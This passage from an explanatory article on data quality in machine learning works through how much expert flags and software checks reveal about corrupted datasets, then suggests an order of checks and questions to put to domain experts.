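Half of the flagged datasets are corrupted, so an alarm raises the chance of corruption from 20% to 50%. Without an alarm, the chance falls only to about 14% (120 out of 840). The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of corruption after an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 14% |
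| 5% of datasets are corrupted | 17% | 3% |
| 50% of datasets are corrupted | 80% | 40% |
| Experts flag 25% of corrupted datasets | 38% | 17% |
| Experts flag 80% of corrupted datasets | 67% | 5% |
| Experts wrongly flag 2% of sound datasets | 83% | 13% |
| Experts wrongly flag 30% of sound datasets | 25% | 18% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more informative, but it hardly makes the absence of one more reassuring. For that, experts have to catch more of the faults. The 25% in the table is how often data scientists noticed the faults planted in the census data, and at that rate the absence of an alarm is very little evidence that the data is sound.

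The same arithmetic shows why a language model's reports need checking. Suppose again that 20% of models are flawed, and use the rates from Liu and Yang's test. If any reported problem counts as an alarm, an alarm raises the chance that a model is flawed from 20% to only about 22%, because sound models nearly always trigger one too. If an alarm counts only when the first problem listed passes the program's check, the chance rises to about 49%. The results would probably be worse for smaller or less familiar flaws.

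Running software first can make it more reassuring when experts don't flag a dataset. Suppose software finds and fixes 100 of the 200 corrupted datasets, all of which the experts would have missed. The experts still flag 80 of the remaining 100. A dataset they flag then has a 47% chance of being corrupted, about the same as before, but one they don't flag has only about a 2% chance. This is the best case, since in practice software and experts will catch some of the same faults.

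### What to run first, and what to ask

Nobody seems to have tested different orders against each other, but the costs and the cases above suggest this one:

1. Ask an expert what the label means and whether it answers the question that matters. This takes minutes, and it would have saved the OncoTraj team from repairing features for a useless label.
2. Run the software that reads code, and look for duplicates and related records in the training and test data.
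3. Check the values against a schema that an expert has helped to write. Count repeated values, test each column alone and rebuild the features without later records.
4. Ask experts about the features the model relies on most. A language model can suggest which ones to discuss, provided that a program checks its claims first.
5. Test the model on data from another place and a later period.
6. Once the model is in use, keep comparing the incoming data with the training data.

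For the fourth step, the expert should see each feature's full definition, its units, how often it is missing, its most common values and a few of the original records. The model's accuracy is better left out, because a leak can make it look excellent. Useful questions include:

- Who records this value, and when?
- Can it change after the outcome?
- What do staff enter when they can't measure it?
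- Do patients with this value get different treatment?
- How high would you expect their risk to be?

A nurse could have explained the false coma scores if asked the third question, and the doctors on the pneumonia project could have explained the asthma pattern if asked the fourth. The expert should answer the last question before seeing the model's predictions, as the intensive care clinicians did.
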